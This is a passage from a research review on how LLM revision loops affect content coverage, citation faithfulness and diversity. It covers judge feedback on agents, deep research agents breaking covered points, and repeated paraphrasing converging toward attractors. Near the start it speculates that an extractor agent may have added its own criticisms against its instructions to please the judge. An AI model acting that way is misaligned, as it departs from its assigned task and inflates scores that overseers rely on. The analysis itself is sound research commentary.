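| Analyzer | 7.99 → 8.14 → 7.71 | 7.37 → 7.90 → 7.37 | 8.63 → 8.74 → 8.68 | 8.12 → 8.05 → 7.88 |
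| Reviewer | 8.11 → 8.47 → 7.92 | 7.25 → 7.48 → 6.92 | 8.27 → 8.81 → 8.76 | 8.33 → 8.63 → 7.89 |
| Citation | 7.83 → 8.67 → 8.56 | 6.96 → 8.08 → 7.94 | 8.24 → 8.42 → 8.38 | 8.30 → 8.85 → 8.79 |

The first round of feedback raised 15 of the 16 scores. The second lowered 12 of them, which led Al Azher and colleagues to call it counterproductive. But ten scores still ended higher than they were without feedback. The average over all 16 rose from 7.58 to 8.01 after the first round, then fell to 7.93 after the second, losing only about a fifth of the gain.

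The losses also varied by agent. The reviewer lost more than half a point on three criteria and ended below its starting level on all three. The analyzer ended below its starting level on two criteria and at it on one. The citation agent lost at most 0.14 on any criterion, and the extractor improved throughout.

The rule for triggering feedback may have contributed to the decline in coverage. After round one, the average scores for the analyzer (8.21), reviewer (8.35) and citation agent (8.51) were above the threshold of 8, so a typical list from these agents no longer needed rewriting. Only the extractor, at 6.98, was still well below it. Al Azher and colleagues repeated the loop to study its effects, but don't make clear whether they also rewrote lists that had already passed. If they did, much of the decline comes from revisions that the system would normally have skipped.

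The extractor's steady improvement is not entirely reassuring either. It is supposed to copy weaknesses that the authors admit, without inferring anything. The rise in its originality score from 5.33 to 6.48 could mean that it found less obvious admissions in the text, or that it started adding its own criticisms in response to the judge's comments, against its instructions.

Al Azher and colleagues also found a problem with this kind of judging. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini scored the output of four combinations of agents, from the extractor alone to all four agents together. Without the reference list, it gave every combination 4.00 for faithfulness, 3.00 for soundness and 3.98 or 3.99 for importance. With the reference list, soundness ranged from 2.30 for the extractor alone to 3.71 for all four. They concluded that the judge is reliable only when it has a reference.

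The 16 scores in the table come from judging without a reference. They differ between agents, so this rubric may be more sensitive than the one in the separate test. But the judge that gave the scores had also written the feedback, as in the patent experiment by Koike-Akino and colleagues. Al Azher and colleagues don't report GPT-4o mini's coverage before and after feedback, so its lists could have lost reference points in round one, while the scores were rising, or regained some in round two, while most of the scores were falling.

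## Do revised reports lose content they already had?

Al Azher and colleagues compared coverage with and without feedback, but they didn't follow individual points from one version to the next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for long research reports in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. They tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, and scored each version of a report against the same list of points. On average the agents carried out over 90% of the revision requests. But the first revision also damaged points that a report already covered, 31% of them when the request was for new content and 21% when it was only about format.

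### How the test counts gains and losses

The test suite, called Mr Dre, has 266 research questions from three existing collections. Each question comes with an expert-written list of criteria that a good report should meet, and the lists average between 13 and 26 criteria, depending on the collection. GPT-4.1-mini acts as the judge. It gives each criterion a score s of 0 if the report doesn't cover it, 0.5 for partial coverage and 1 for complete coverage. Important criteria have a larger weight w:

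coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A few criteria describe errors that a report should avoid. These have negative weights and don't count in the denominator.

After the first draft, the agent receives one of three kinds of feedback, together with its earlier report:

- Content feedback asks for a point that the report lacks or covers only in part. A model turns an unmet criterion into a message that a user might write, such as a request to explain how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one.
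- Format feedback asks for a change in structure or style, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms. It shouldn't require any change in content, and two of the researchers checked 50 of these requests and found none that did.
- Reflection feedback consists of one sentence, "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The first two are external feedback, since the agent never sees the criteria or the judge's scores. Two rates then describe what a revision did:

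incorporation rate = requested criteria that score 1 after the revision / all requested criteria

break rate = criteria that score lower after the revision / criteria that scored above 0 before it

For format feedback, the incorporation rate is the share of revisions that the judge found had followed the request. A fall from 1 to 0.5 counts as a break, just as a fall from 1 to 0 does, so a break doesn't always mean that a point has vanished.

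In one case, the feedback on an article about the software company Palantir was to vary the sentence lengths. The rewritten passage keeps the founders, the origin of the company's name and its product for intelligence agencies. It leaves out the product for commercial clients and a closing discussion of the move beyond government contracts, although neither was related to the feedback.

### The first revision

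The table gives the change in coverage, in percentage points, and the break rate for each agent, averaged over the three collections.

| Agent | Content: coverage | Content: breaks | Format: coverage | Format: breaks | Reflection: coverage | Reflection: breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | −5.9 | 29.7% | −3.2 | 14.8% | −2.1 | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | −10.1 | 34.3% | −14.5 | 27.8% | −5.9 | 20.5% |
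| LangChain Open Deep Research | −8.5 | 38.6% | −6.4 | 23.9% | +3.6 | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | −5.0 | 31.5% | −7.4 | 23.2% | −0.3 | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | +0.3 | 23.5% | −2.1 | 14.0% | −0.5 | 11.4% |

Four of the five agents lost coverage after content feedback, even though the feedback named a missing point and they usually added it. Format feedback lowered coverage for all five. These drops were statistically significant. With reflection, only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents had a significant drop, and LangChain's improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific request leads an agent to edit more aggressively than a vague one does.

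A report can get worse even when an agent follows over 90% of requests, because a revision adds only the few points the user asks for but can damage any of the points already there. Suppose a question has 20 equally weighted criteria and the draft fully covers 12 of them, or 60%. The user asks for one more and the agent adds it. At a break rate of 30%, the same revision damages about 3.6 of the original 12. If those points disappear completely, the report is left with 9.4 points and coverage falls to 47%. If each loses half its score, the report is left with the equivalent of 11.2 points, or 56%. To avoid a net loss, the break rate would have to stay below about 8% in the first case and 17% in the second.

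With content feedback, the agents lost an average of about six points of coverage, which is between these two outcomes. Partial breaks probably explain some of this. A revision can also add content that nobody requested, which the break rate doesn't count.

Format feedback did little to raise presentation scores, even though it should be the clearest case of giving up content for polish. A judge scored presentation by answering ten questions about each report's structure, consistency and clarity. After format feedback, the score rose by half a point for OpenAI's agent and fell for the other four. First drafts already scored 90% or more, so there was little room to improve, and the general questions may not capture changes such as a new glossary. Reflection came closer to trading content for polish. Perplexity's agent gained 4.4 points for presentation and lost 5.9 for coverage, while OpenAI's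 gained 1.5 and lost 2.1.

Citations also got worse. Chen and colleagues measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. With content feedback, it fell by 10 to 17 points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the collection, and the average number of supported claims in its reports dropped from 20.6 to 11.4. Perplexity's agent lost 56 to 67 points after reflection, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. DR Tulu was the most stable, with changes between −5.8 and +1.0 points across the three kinds of feedback. The break rate doesn't measure this damage, since a point can keep its full score after its source disappears.

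### Simpler explanations for the breaks

Shorter reports can't explain all of the loss. Chen and colleagues counted the factual claims in each report for every agent except Tongyi, which isn't trained to cite sources. After content feedback, reports from LangChain's agent contained slightly more claims than before (63.6, up from 62.0), yet the agent had the highest break rate of the five. It must have replaced some of the content the experts wanted with other content.

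Length does seem to matter elsewhere. After format feedback, Perplexity's agent cut about a fifth of its claims and had its worst result for coverage. LangChain's gain from reflection came with 17% more claims, and the test doesn't penalize length. However, LangChain's citation faithfulness fell.

A revision can also keep a point but make it inaccurate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a series of reversible edits to documents, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging it back, then compared the result with the original. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors.

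Errors by the judge could also explain the breaks. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 breaks and agreed with 95.0% of the judge's scores for the first version and 96.7% for the second. A break is real only if both scores are right, so about 92% of breaks would be real if the errors are independent. The reviewers could see the judge's scores, which may have made them more likely to agree. Still, the judge would have to be far less accurate than this for its errors alone to produce break rates of 20% or 30%.

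The explanation I find most convincing is that the agents write a new report instead of editing the old one. A new report will miss some points that the first one happened to include. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested this idea with three models in LangChain's framework, which repeats the research and rewrites the report from scratch at every turn. They measured how many five-word sequences from the second version reappeared in the third, and how many satisfied criteria the third version lost:

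| Model | Five-word sequences kept | Satisfied criteria lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.7% | 9.0% |

The models that kept more of their text lost fewer points. Three models aren't enough to prove that rewriting caused the losses, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also searched far more than the others. But the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that edits its draft section by section and scored slightly higher after three rounds than before them, which is consistent with rewriting being the cause.

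Sabharwal and colleagues also show that a stable score can mask lost content. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised its reports after a plain request to reflect, it gained 199 criteria and lost 198. Coverage for Tongyi and DR Tulu also changed little after reflection, but gains may have offset losses there too, because both models lost about a tenth of what they had covered.

Chen and colleagues could have measured the effect of starting again by having each agent write two independent first drafts. If the second missed about 30% of what the first covered, the feedback itself would have done little harm. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the break rate comes from the feedback and how much from ordinary variation between drafts.

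### Four versions of the same report

To study longer revision, Chen and colleagues used 75 of the questions and made one new content request per turn, up to the fourth version. They compared each agent's coverage with the score it would get if it fulfilled every request and never broke anything. By the fourth version, the gap ranged from 9% for OpenAI's agent to 26% for Perplexity's. Tongyi and Perplexity's agent improved little or got worse. The other three improved gradually as their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%.

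Some of the lost points were ones that earlier feedback had requested. The second version from Perplexity's agent met 90% of requests, but the fourth met only 66% of all requests made up to then. The figure would be almost exactly the same if the agent met 90% of new requests and each later revision undid 30% of earlier fixes. That 30% is close to the rate at which the agent broke other content, so points the user had requested seem to have been no safer than the rest. Forgotten instructions are an unlikely cause, since the earlier feedback was still in the prompt.

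Repeated reflection also lowered coverage and citation quality, so LangChain's gain from one round of reflection is weak evidence that further rounds would bring more gains. The section "Why can a second round of feedback make the result worse?" discusses how gains and losses add up.

Asking for several points at once worked better. As the number of points requested in one message increased, coverage rose for every agent, incorporation stayed high and break rates fell. The rise in coverage makes sense because putting three requests in one message means the report is rewritten once instead of three times. In the example with 12 covered points, that single revision would add three points while putting 3.6 at risk.

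The lower break rate is more surprising. Chen and colleagues think that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more targets to fix. But part of the effect may come from how the rate is calculated. The points that could break include partly covered ones, which can also be targets for feedback. Once the agent completes such a point, it can't break. A longer list of requests could therefore lower the break rate by getting more of these points completed, even if the agent treated the rest of the report exactly as before.

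### Two attempted repairs

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to prevent breaks. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a plan of insertions, deletions and modifications. Each step quoted a short phrase from the report to mark the exact place to edit, and the agent was told to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report in place of the agent. Qwen3-30B is a fairly small open model that is good at following instructions, and it had access to web search.

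They tested both repairs with OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu on the 75 questions. The results for content feedback were:

| Agent | Method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No repair | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | No repair | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
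| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

The edit plan cut the break rate by almost half, and the reviser cut it by more than 60%. Both agents then gained coverage, so much of the loss can be avoided without a better research model. This also supports the idea that rewriting the whole report causes much of the loss.

The reviser still broke about a tenth of the points the report already covered. Some of these breaks may be noise, because the judge can score a passage differently after a light edit. Citations are a more serious problem. For OpenAI's agent, the method that preserved the most points also reduced citation faithfulness the most. The reviser receives the question, the report and the feedback, but not the pages the agent found during its research, which may make it harder to keep claims and sources together.

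Neither repair helped much with format feedback. The edit plan lowered the break rate from 19.1% to 14.5% for OpenAI's agent and from 13.1% to 12.1% for DR Tulu, and the reviser lowered it less. Coverage still fell in every case. A request to change the style throughout a report is hard to turn into a few local edits. The section "Which ways of revising keep more of the breadth?" covers other approaches.

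Chen and colleagues also ran a stronger model, o3-deep-research, on ten questions. It met 80% of content requests but broke 19.1% of covered points, and its coverage fell by 11.3 points. It broke 8.4% of covered points with format feedback and 4.6% with reflection. These break rates are lower than those of the o4-mini version, but ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison.

Newer models can still make this kind of mistake. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 842 revisions by models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Of these revisions, 44% addressed all of the feedback, but many of those still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This happened more on tasks with many separate criteria than on coding tasks.

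### Losing points does not make reports alike

All of these measurements compare a report with its own earlier version, so they show a loss of breadth within a document, not a loss of diversity across outputs. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the revised reports with one another, and the break rate can't substitute for that comparison.

Suppose two drafts cover the same 12 points and each revision drops 30% of them at random. On average, each report keeps 8.4 points and the two share only 5.9, so the reports have become narrower and less alike. Now suppose the drafts share eight standard points and each has four unusual ones of its own. If revision removes the unusual points, both reports cover the same eight points. The break rate would be about the same in both cases (30% and 33%).

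## Do different drafts become more alike when a model keeps rewriting them?

To tell whether rewriting makes drafts more alike, one has to compare the drafts with each other before and after, which break rates don't do. The little direct evidence suggests that a single rewrite makes drafts more similar in style, while their subject matter mostly stays different. Many more studies follow one text through repeated rewriting, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence that different texts converge.

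Most of these experiments repeat a fixed instruction, such as a request to rephrase, without any written feedback, so they test only the revision half of the refinement loop.

### Rewriting as a Markov chain

Geng and colleagues treat repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, where each possible text is a state, each rewrite is a step, and the next text depends only on the current one. This description fits a loop with no memory of earlier versions better than it fits Self-Refine.

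A transition matrix, P, lists the probability that each text turns into each other text. Every row adds up to 1. Suppose texts come in only two styles, A and B, and a model prefers A:

| Current version | Next version in A | Next version in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three terms describe where such a chain can end up:

- A fixed point is a text that the model always returns unchanged.
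- A cycle is a set of texts that follow one another in a fixed order, like the two sentences about a prologue that Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating.
- A recurrent class is a group of texts that can all turn into one another but never into anything outside the group. A fixed point is a recurrent class with one member.

Suppose one group of texts starts entirely in style A and another entirely in style B. If *a* is the share of a group in style A, the share after the next rewrite is 0.9*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*), or 0.5 + 0.4*a*. Each rewrite therefore shrinks the gap between the two groups' shares to 40% of its previous size, from 1 to 0.4 and then 0.16. Both shares approach 83%.

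A similar result holds for any number of texts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the same rewriting step applies to both distributions, then

D(pP‖qP) ≤ D(p‖q)

The proof that Geng and colleagues give is short. For each possible next text j, the log-sum inequality gives

(Σᵢ pᵢPᵢⱼ) log(Σᵢ pᵢPᵢⱼ / Σᵢ qᵢPᵢⱼ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢPᵢⱼ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

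Summing over all j gives the result, because each row of P sums to 1. So two collections of drafts can't become easier to tell apart when the same model rewrites both in the same way. They may stay just as easy to tell apart, though. For example, a model that always swaps A for B and B for A keeps the gap at 1 after every rewrite.

Variety within a single group behaves differently. Entropy measures this variety as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the group's texts in style i. It is 0 bits if all the texts share one style and 1 bit if the two styles are equally common.

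| Rewrites | Gap between all-A and all-B groups | KL divergence, all-A from all-B (bits) | Entropy, 50/50 group | Entropy, all-B group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Long run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mixed group loses variety with every rewrite, while the all-B group first gains one bit of entropy and then loses some of it. Entropy can fall only when the columns of the matrix, unlike its rows, don't all add up to 1. This happens when a model's rewrites favour certain forms, and here the A column adds up to 1.4.

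The gap can shrink without the texts becoming less varied. Suppose a model ignores the draft and writes in A or B with equal chances. After one rewrite, the two groups are indistinguishable because no trace of the original drafts remains, yet their variety is as high as it can be. Even with the matrix above, two texts picked at random in the long run have different styles 28% of the time.

Drafts can also become more alike in wording while still differing in meaning. Suppose each text has one of two meanings, X or Y, and rewriting changes its style as before but never its meaning. The X texts and the Y texts then form separate recurrent classes. If all four combinations of style and meaning start out equally common, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.65 bits. The loss is entirely in style, and the one bit from meaning remains however many times the texts are rewritten.

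Real models preserve content less reliably than this. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping a rare fact, and later rewrites cannot restore it, about 82% of texts would still contain the fact after 10 rewrites, but only about 36% after 50.

### Repeated rephrasing of one sentence

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each model rephrased the opening sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news stories for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, the output usually stopped changing or began repeating in a short cycle within a few rounds.

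With sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. In a 500-round test at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 104 to 163 distinct sentences per chain, depending on the type of text. New sentences appeared at least once every two rounds or so at the start, but only once every three to six rounds after round 50. Even so, 66% to 76% of the chains produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds.

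New wording doesn't necessarily add substance. Llama-3.1-8B started from the five-word sentence "We begin with a prologue." After 50 sampled rewrites, the text had grown to 36 words and described the prologue as offering essential background information and laying a solid foundation for what follows, though nothing in the original supports either addition.

Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences but didn't stop exact repeats. Alternating GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't stop them either. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it rarely repeated a paragraph exactly, but individual sentences still came back often. For example, "Suddenly, the ghost appears" came back 41 times in 50 rounds.

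Counting exact repeats misses near-copies. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used normalised edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters one has to change to turn one text into another. Eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. One sentence about the US Senate filibuster switched between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection".

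The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so a score of 1 means the text alternates perfectly between two versions. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Polishing paragraphs also produced this pattern, with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing them. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. When the prompt included both the current version and the one before it, and asked for something different from both, the chains settled into cycles of three versions.

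Some of this may come from the method. In every round, Wang and colleagues sampled ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours the forms the model is most likely to produce. When they kept a random candidate instead, the alternation weakened.

These experiments follow each text separately. Two sentences could each alternate forever between their own two forms without becoming more alike.

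### Fifty abstracts that settled separately

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) has the same limitation. In this study, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from the machine-learning conference ICML for ten rounds. Each prompt contained the title, the latest version, and an instruction to improve clarity, coherence, conciseness and style without changing the technical content.

An abstract counted as approximately settled once two revisions in a row had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. It reached an exact fixed point once a revision left it unchanged.

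| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that approximately settled | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds to approximate settling | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% |
| Average rounds to exact fixed point | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Average edit distance in round ten | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |
| Abstracts unchanged in round ten | 56% | 92% |

Some abstracts that reached an "exact fixed point" changed again in later rounds. At the default temperature, 94% of abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% did so in round ten.

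At that temperature, the average edit distance from version t to the next closely followed an exponential curve:

edit distance ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The part above the floor of 0.0070 shrinks by about 60% per round, which happens to be the same rate as in the two-style example. The fit is very close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three adjustable parameters should fit ten points fairly well.

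Some of the difference between the studies probably comes from the instructions. The prompt for the abstracts encouraged the text to stop changing, because it told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms. The paraphrasing prompts asked for different wording every time, and the text kept changing.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten abstracts from the runs at temperature 0, scoring them from 1 to 5:

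| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| After one round | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| After ten rounds | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The judge preferred the final version of all ten. These scores are hard to trust, because at temperature 0 very little changed after the first round or two, yet the conciseness and style scores rose by almost a point between round one and round ten. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the three versions, so the judge may have favoured whichever came last.

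More importantly, the study measured how far each abstract moved but not the distance between abstracts, and all fifty could settle at different fixed points. At the default temperature, the fitted edits add up to only about 17% of an abstract's characters over ten rounds. Even if two abstracts moved straight towards each other, they could close only about a third of the largest possible distance, so abstracts on different topics must have stayed well apart in wording.

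A better test would start with several people's drafts of the same abstract and measure the distances between them after each round. A small hint of what it might find comes from 15 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT. Their first revisions at temperature 0 had an average edit distance of 0.076, compared with 0.059 for the 2025 abstracts. Authors in 2025 may already have been writing closer to the style the model revises toward, perhaps because some had used a model to edit their work, but 15 abstracts are too few to tell.

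### More predictable text

A model's preferred forms should show up as lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Wang and colleagues found that each new version in the paraphrasing chains became easier to predict from the previous one. They report a perplexity of 1.19 for GPT-4o-mini, equivalent to a typical probability of 84% per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token.

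As perplexity fell, so did the Vendi Score of the candidates sampled in each round. The alternative rewrites of a single text therefore became less diverse, but this does not show whether different texts became more alike. Models also seem to share some preferred forms. In chains that alternated among several models, Llama 3 8B's perplexity fell even on text that other models had written. Together, these results are good evidence of mode narrowing in wording.

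Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*, found a related pattern in a different kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, rather than writing from left to right. To refine the result, their method blanks out some of the words again and predicts them from the rest of the text. The loop involves no critique or instructions, so it is only loosely comparable to asking a chatbot for a revision.

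In an experiment with generated texts of 512 tokens, more refinement steps lowered perplexity, measured with the older model GPT-2 Large, but also lowered diversity. MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, rose at first and then declined as the number of steps increased.

The "diversity" in this result is variety within a text. For each text, the score multiplies three ratios:

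diversity = Π (distinct n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 2, 3 and 4

The score falls when a text repeats its own phrases, but it doesn't compare texts with each other, so thousands of near-identical texts could all score high. Its decline therefore shows that refined texts became more repetitive, but doesn't show that they became more alike. Repetition also makes text easier to predict, so it may explain part of the improvement in perplexity. MAUVE compares whole collections, so its decline could mean that the texts became more alike, but repetition could also lower it.

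Meshchaninov and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is inherent in intensive refinement, but their own results show that at least its size is not fixed. When a trained error detector chose which words to redo, 128 steps gave both lower perplexity and higher diversity than earlier methods did with 512.

### Passing different texts down the same line

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether different starting texts converge. Like the game in which people whisper a message down a line, the experiment passed each of 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, the model had to rephrase the previous text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The team ran every combination of text, task and model five times, using six models, and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

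For each property, they then fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The differences between the starting texts survive in full if s is 1, and the final value doesn't depend on the starting text if s is 0. Perez and colleagues call the value that the chains move towards an attractor, with strength 1 − s and position I/(1 − s). The two-style example has the same form, with I = 0.5 and s = 0.4 for a single rewrite, so its attractor has a strength of 0.6 and a position of 0.83.

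Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and rephrasing is the closest of the three instructions to revision. Toxicity dropped to near zero very quickly, but positivity kept much of its original spread under rephrasing.

The models also differed in where their rewrites ended up. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. Positivity scores from the two Llama models ended up in two separate clusters, so a single attractor can't describe them.

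Like the shrinking gap in the Markov chain, a high attractor strength shows that the starting values no longer matter, but not that the final texts are alike. Even if the final values scattered at random, s would be close to 0. This may be why a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing with Llama 3 8B, since extra randomness can remove the influence of the starting values. Each score also describes only one property, so two texts can both have a toxicity of zero and have nothing else in common.

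### Less variation between writers after one rewrite

The most direct evidence comes from a study of texts by many different people. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote each text once per prompt. The prompts asked for rephrasing, correct grammar or better flow, among other things.

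The team gave each text a complexity score, which averaged five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. These included the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared how much the scores varied across the 1,000 texts before and after rewriting. For two of the prompts, their published variances give these changes:

| Model and prompt | Abstracts | Stories |
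|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, syntax and grammar | +23% (tests disagree) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the significant reductions in variance as 21% to 50%, although the 18% reduction was significant too. Variance uses squared differences, so a 21% to 50% reduction means the standard deviation fell by 11% to 29%. By this measure, the writers became noticeably more alike but far from identical. Llama's grammar edits widened the spread among abstracts, so rewriting doesn't always make texts more alike.

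Length could account for part of the effect. Longer texts reuse more words, so if the rewrites were more uniform in length, their vocabulary scores would also vary less.

The content seems to have survived fairly well. Embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95 for 87% of texts. Four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average. But these checks can miss small losses. When GPT-3.5 shortened a sample passage about a prisoner, it left out that the straps were leather and the chair was wooden. The section "Does the range of ideas narrow as well as the wording?" covers larger losses of content.

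Each text went through only one rewrite per prompt, so the study can't show whether more rounds would narrow the range further. The GPT-5.5 abstracts changed most in their first round, which suggests that later rounds might add little when the prompt discourages needless edits.

Sourati and colleagues looked for the same trend outside the laboratory, in over 778,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles. Variation in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, but the abstracts had already been growing more uniform. This kind of data also can't be used to distinguish texts that a model polished from texts it wrote from scratch.

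If rewriting removes traces of the original, it should also make it harder to tell who wrote a text. To test this, the team trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. Accuracy fell for all six groups of traits. For political party, based on speeches in the US Congress, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.66 to 0.59; random guessing gives 0.49. The errors skewed towards one party, with the classifiers labelling more of the rewritten speeches as the work of Democrats.

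The KL result implies that a rewrite can't add information about the author, but the drop in accuracy may overstate how much it removes. The classifiers were trained on original texts, so they could have made more errors on rewrites because the style was unfamiliar, even where clues about the author remained. Word counts avoid this problem, and they show that rewriting reduced some differences between groups more than others. Men in Congress used fewer negative emotion words than women, and rewriting shrank this difference from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Men also used fewer social words, but that difference shrank only from 0.36 to 0.28.

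## Does the range of ideas narrow as well as the wording?

Sourati and colleagues found that one rewrite made different writers' styles more alike but kept most of the content. It is harder to test whether refinement also narrows the range of ideas, because a model's first drafts already resemble one another. A fair test has to compare the same model's ideas before and after revision, since a comparison between revised model text and human writing would also pick up that initial similarity.

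### How alike are first drafts?

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "Write a story". Another model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings, and a statistical procedure picked out a small set of the most common words. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels, the name Elias was about 900 times rarer.

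The 88.3% figure is partly a product of the method, because the 11 words were the most common in these same stories. But half of the stories contain a lighthouse, and the way the words were chosen can't explain that.

Arguments show a similar pattern. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared five models with 1,039 essays by invited writers from 195 *New York Times* debates. An LLM judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments in the same debate substantially overlapped. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of 100 sampled pairs.

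The score is the chance that an argument has no match in a random sample of m arguments from its group. For an argument with d matches in a group of n, this is

unique rate = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument that one other writer shares scores 35/70, or 0.5. Averaged over all arguments, the rate was 65.3% for people and 3.4% for models. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models defended basic hygiene but opposed the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took that position.

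Each model contributed only one representative argument per debate, so the 3.4% measures agreement between models and does not capture variety within one model's answers. When Kim and colleagues instead asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the unique rate rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments.

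Refinement can remove much more diversity in an experiment that starts from a deliberately varied set of drafts than in one that starts from near-identical drafts.

### Ideas before and after revision

There is little direct evidence. Three experiments measured the variety of ideas or stories with and without revision by models alone, and their results conflict. All three used models far behind the best of late 2026. Another experiment, on ideation over 12 turns, is covered in the section "Do more capable models escape the trade-off?"

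In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), Ueda, Hirota and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose research ideas on seven AI topics, then criticise and revise them for up to four rounds. Each row of the table covers 700 ideas. An idea counted as a duplicate if the similarity between its embedding and another idea's was above 0.8. GPT-4 also ranked ideas from each longer loop against those from the one-round loop, so 50% in the last column would mean a tie.

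| Rounds of critique and revision | Ideas that were not duplicates | Share of GPT-4's top 20 that came from the longer loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | – |
| 1 | 77% | – |
| 2 | 80% | 48% |
| 3 | 85% | 47% |
| 4 | 86% | 48% |

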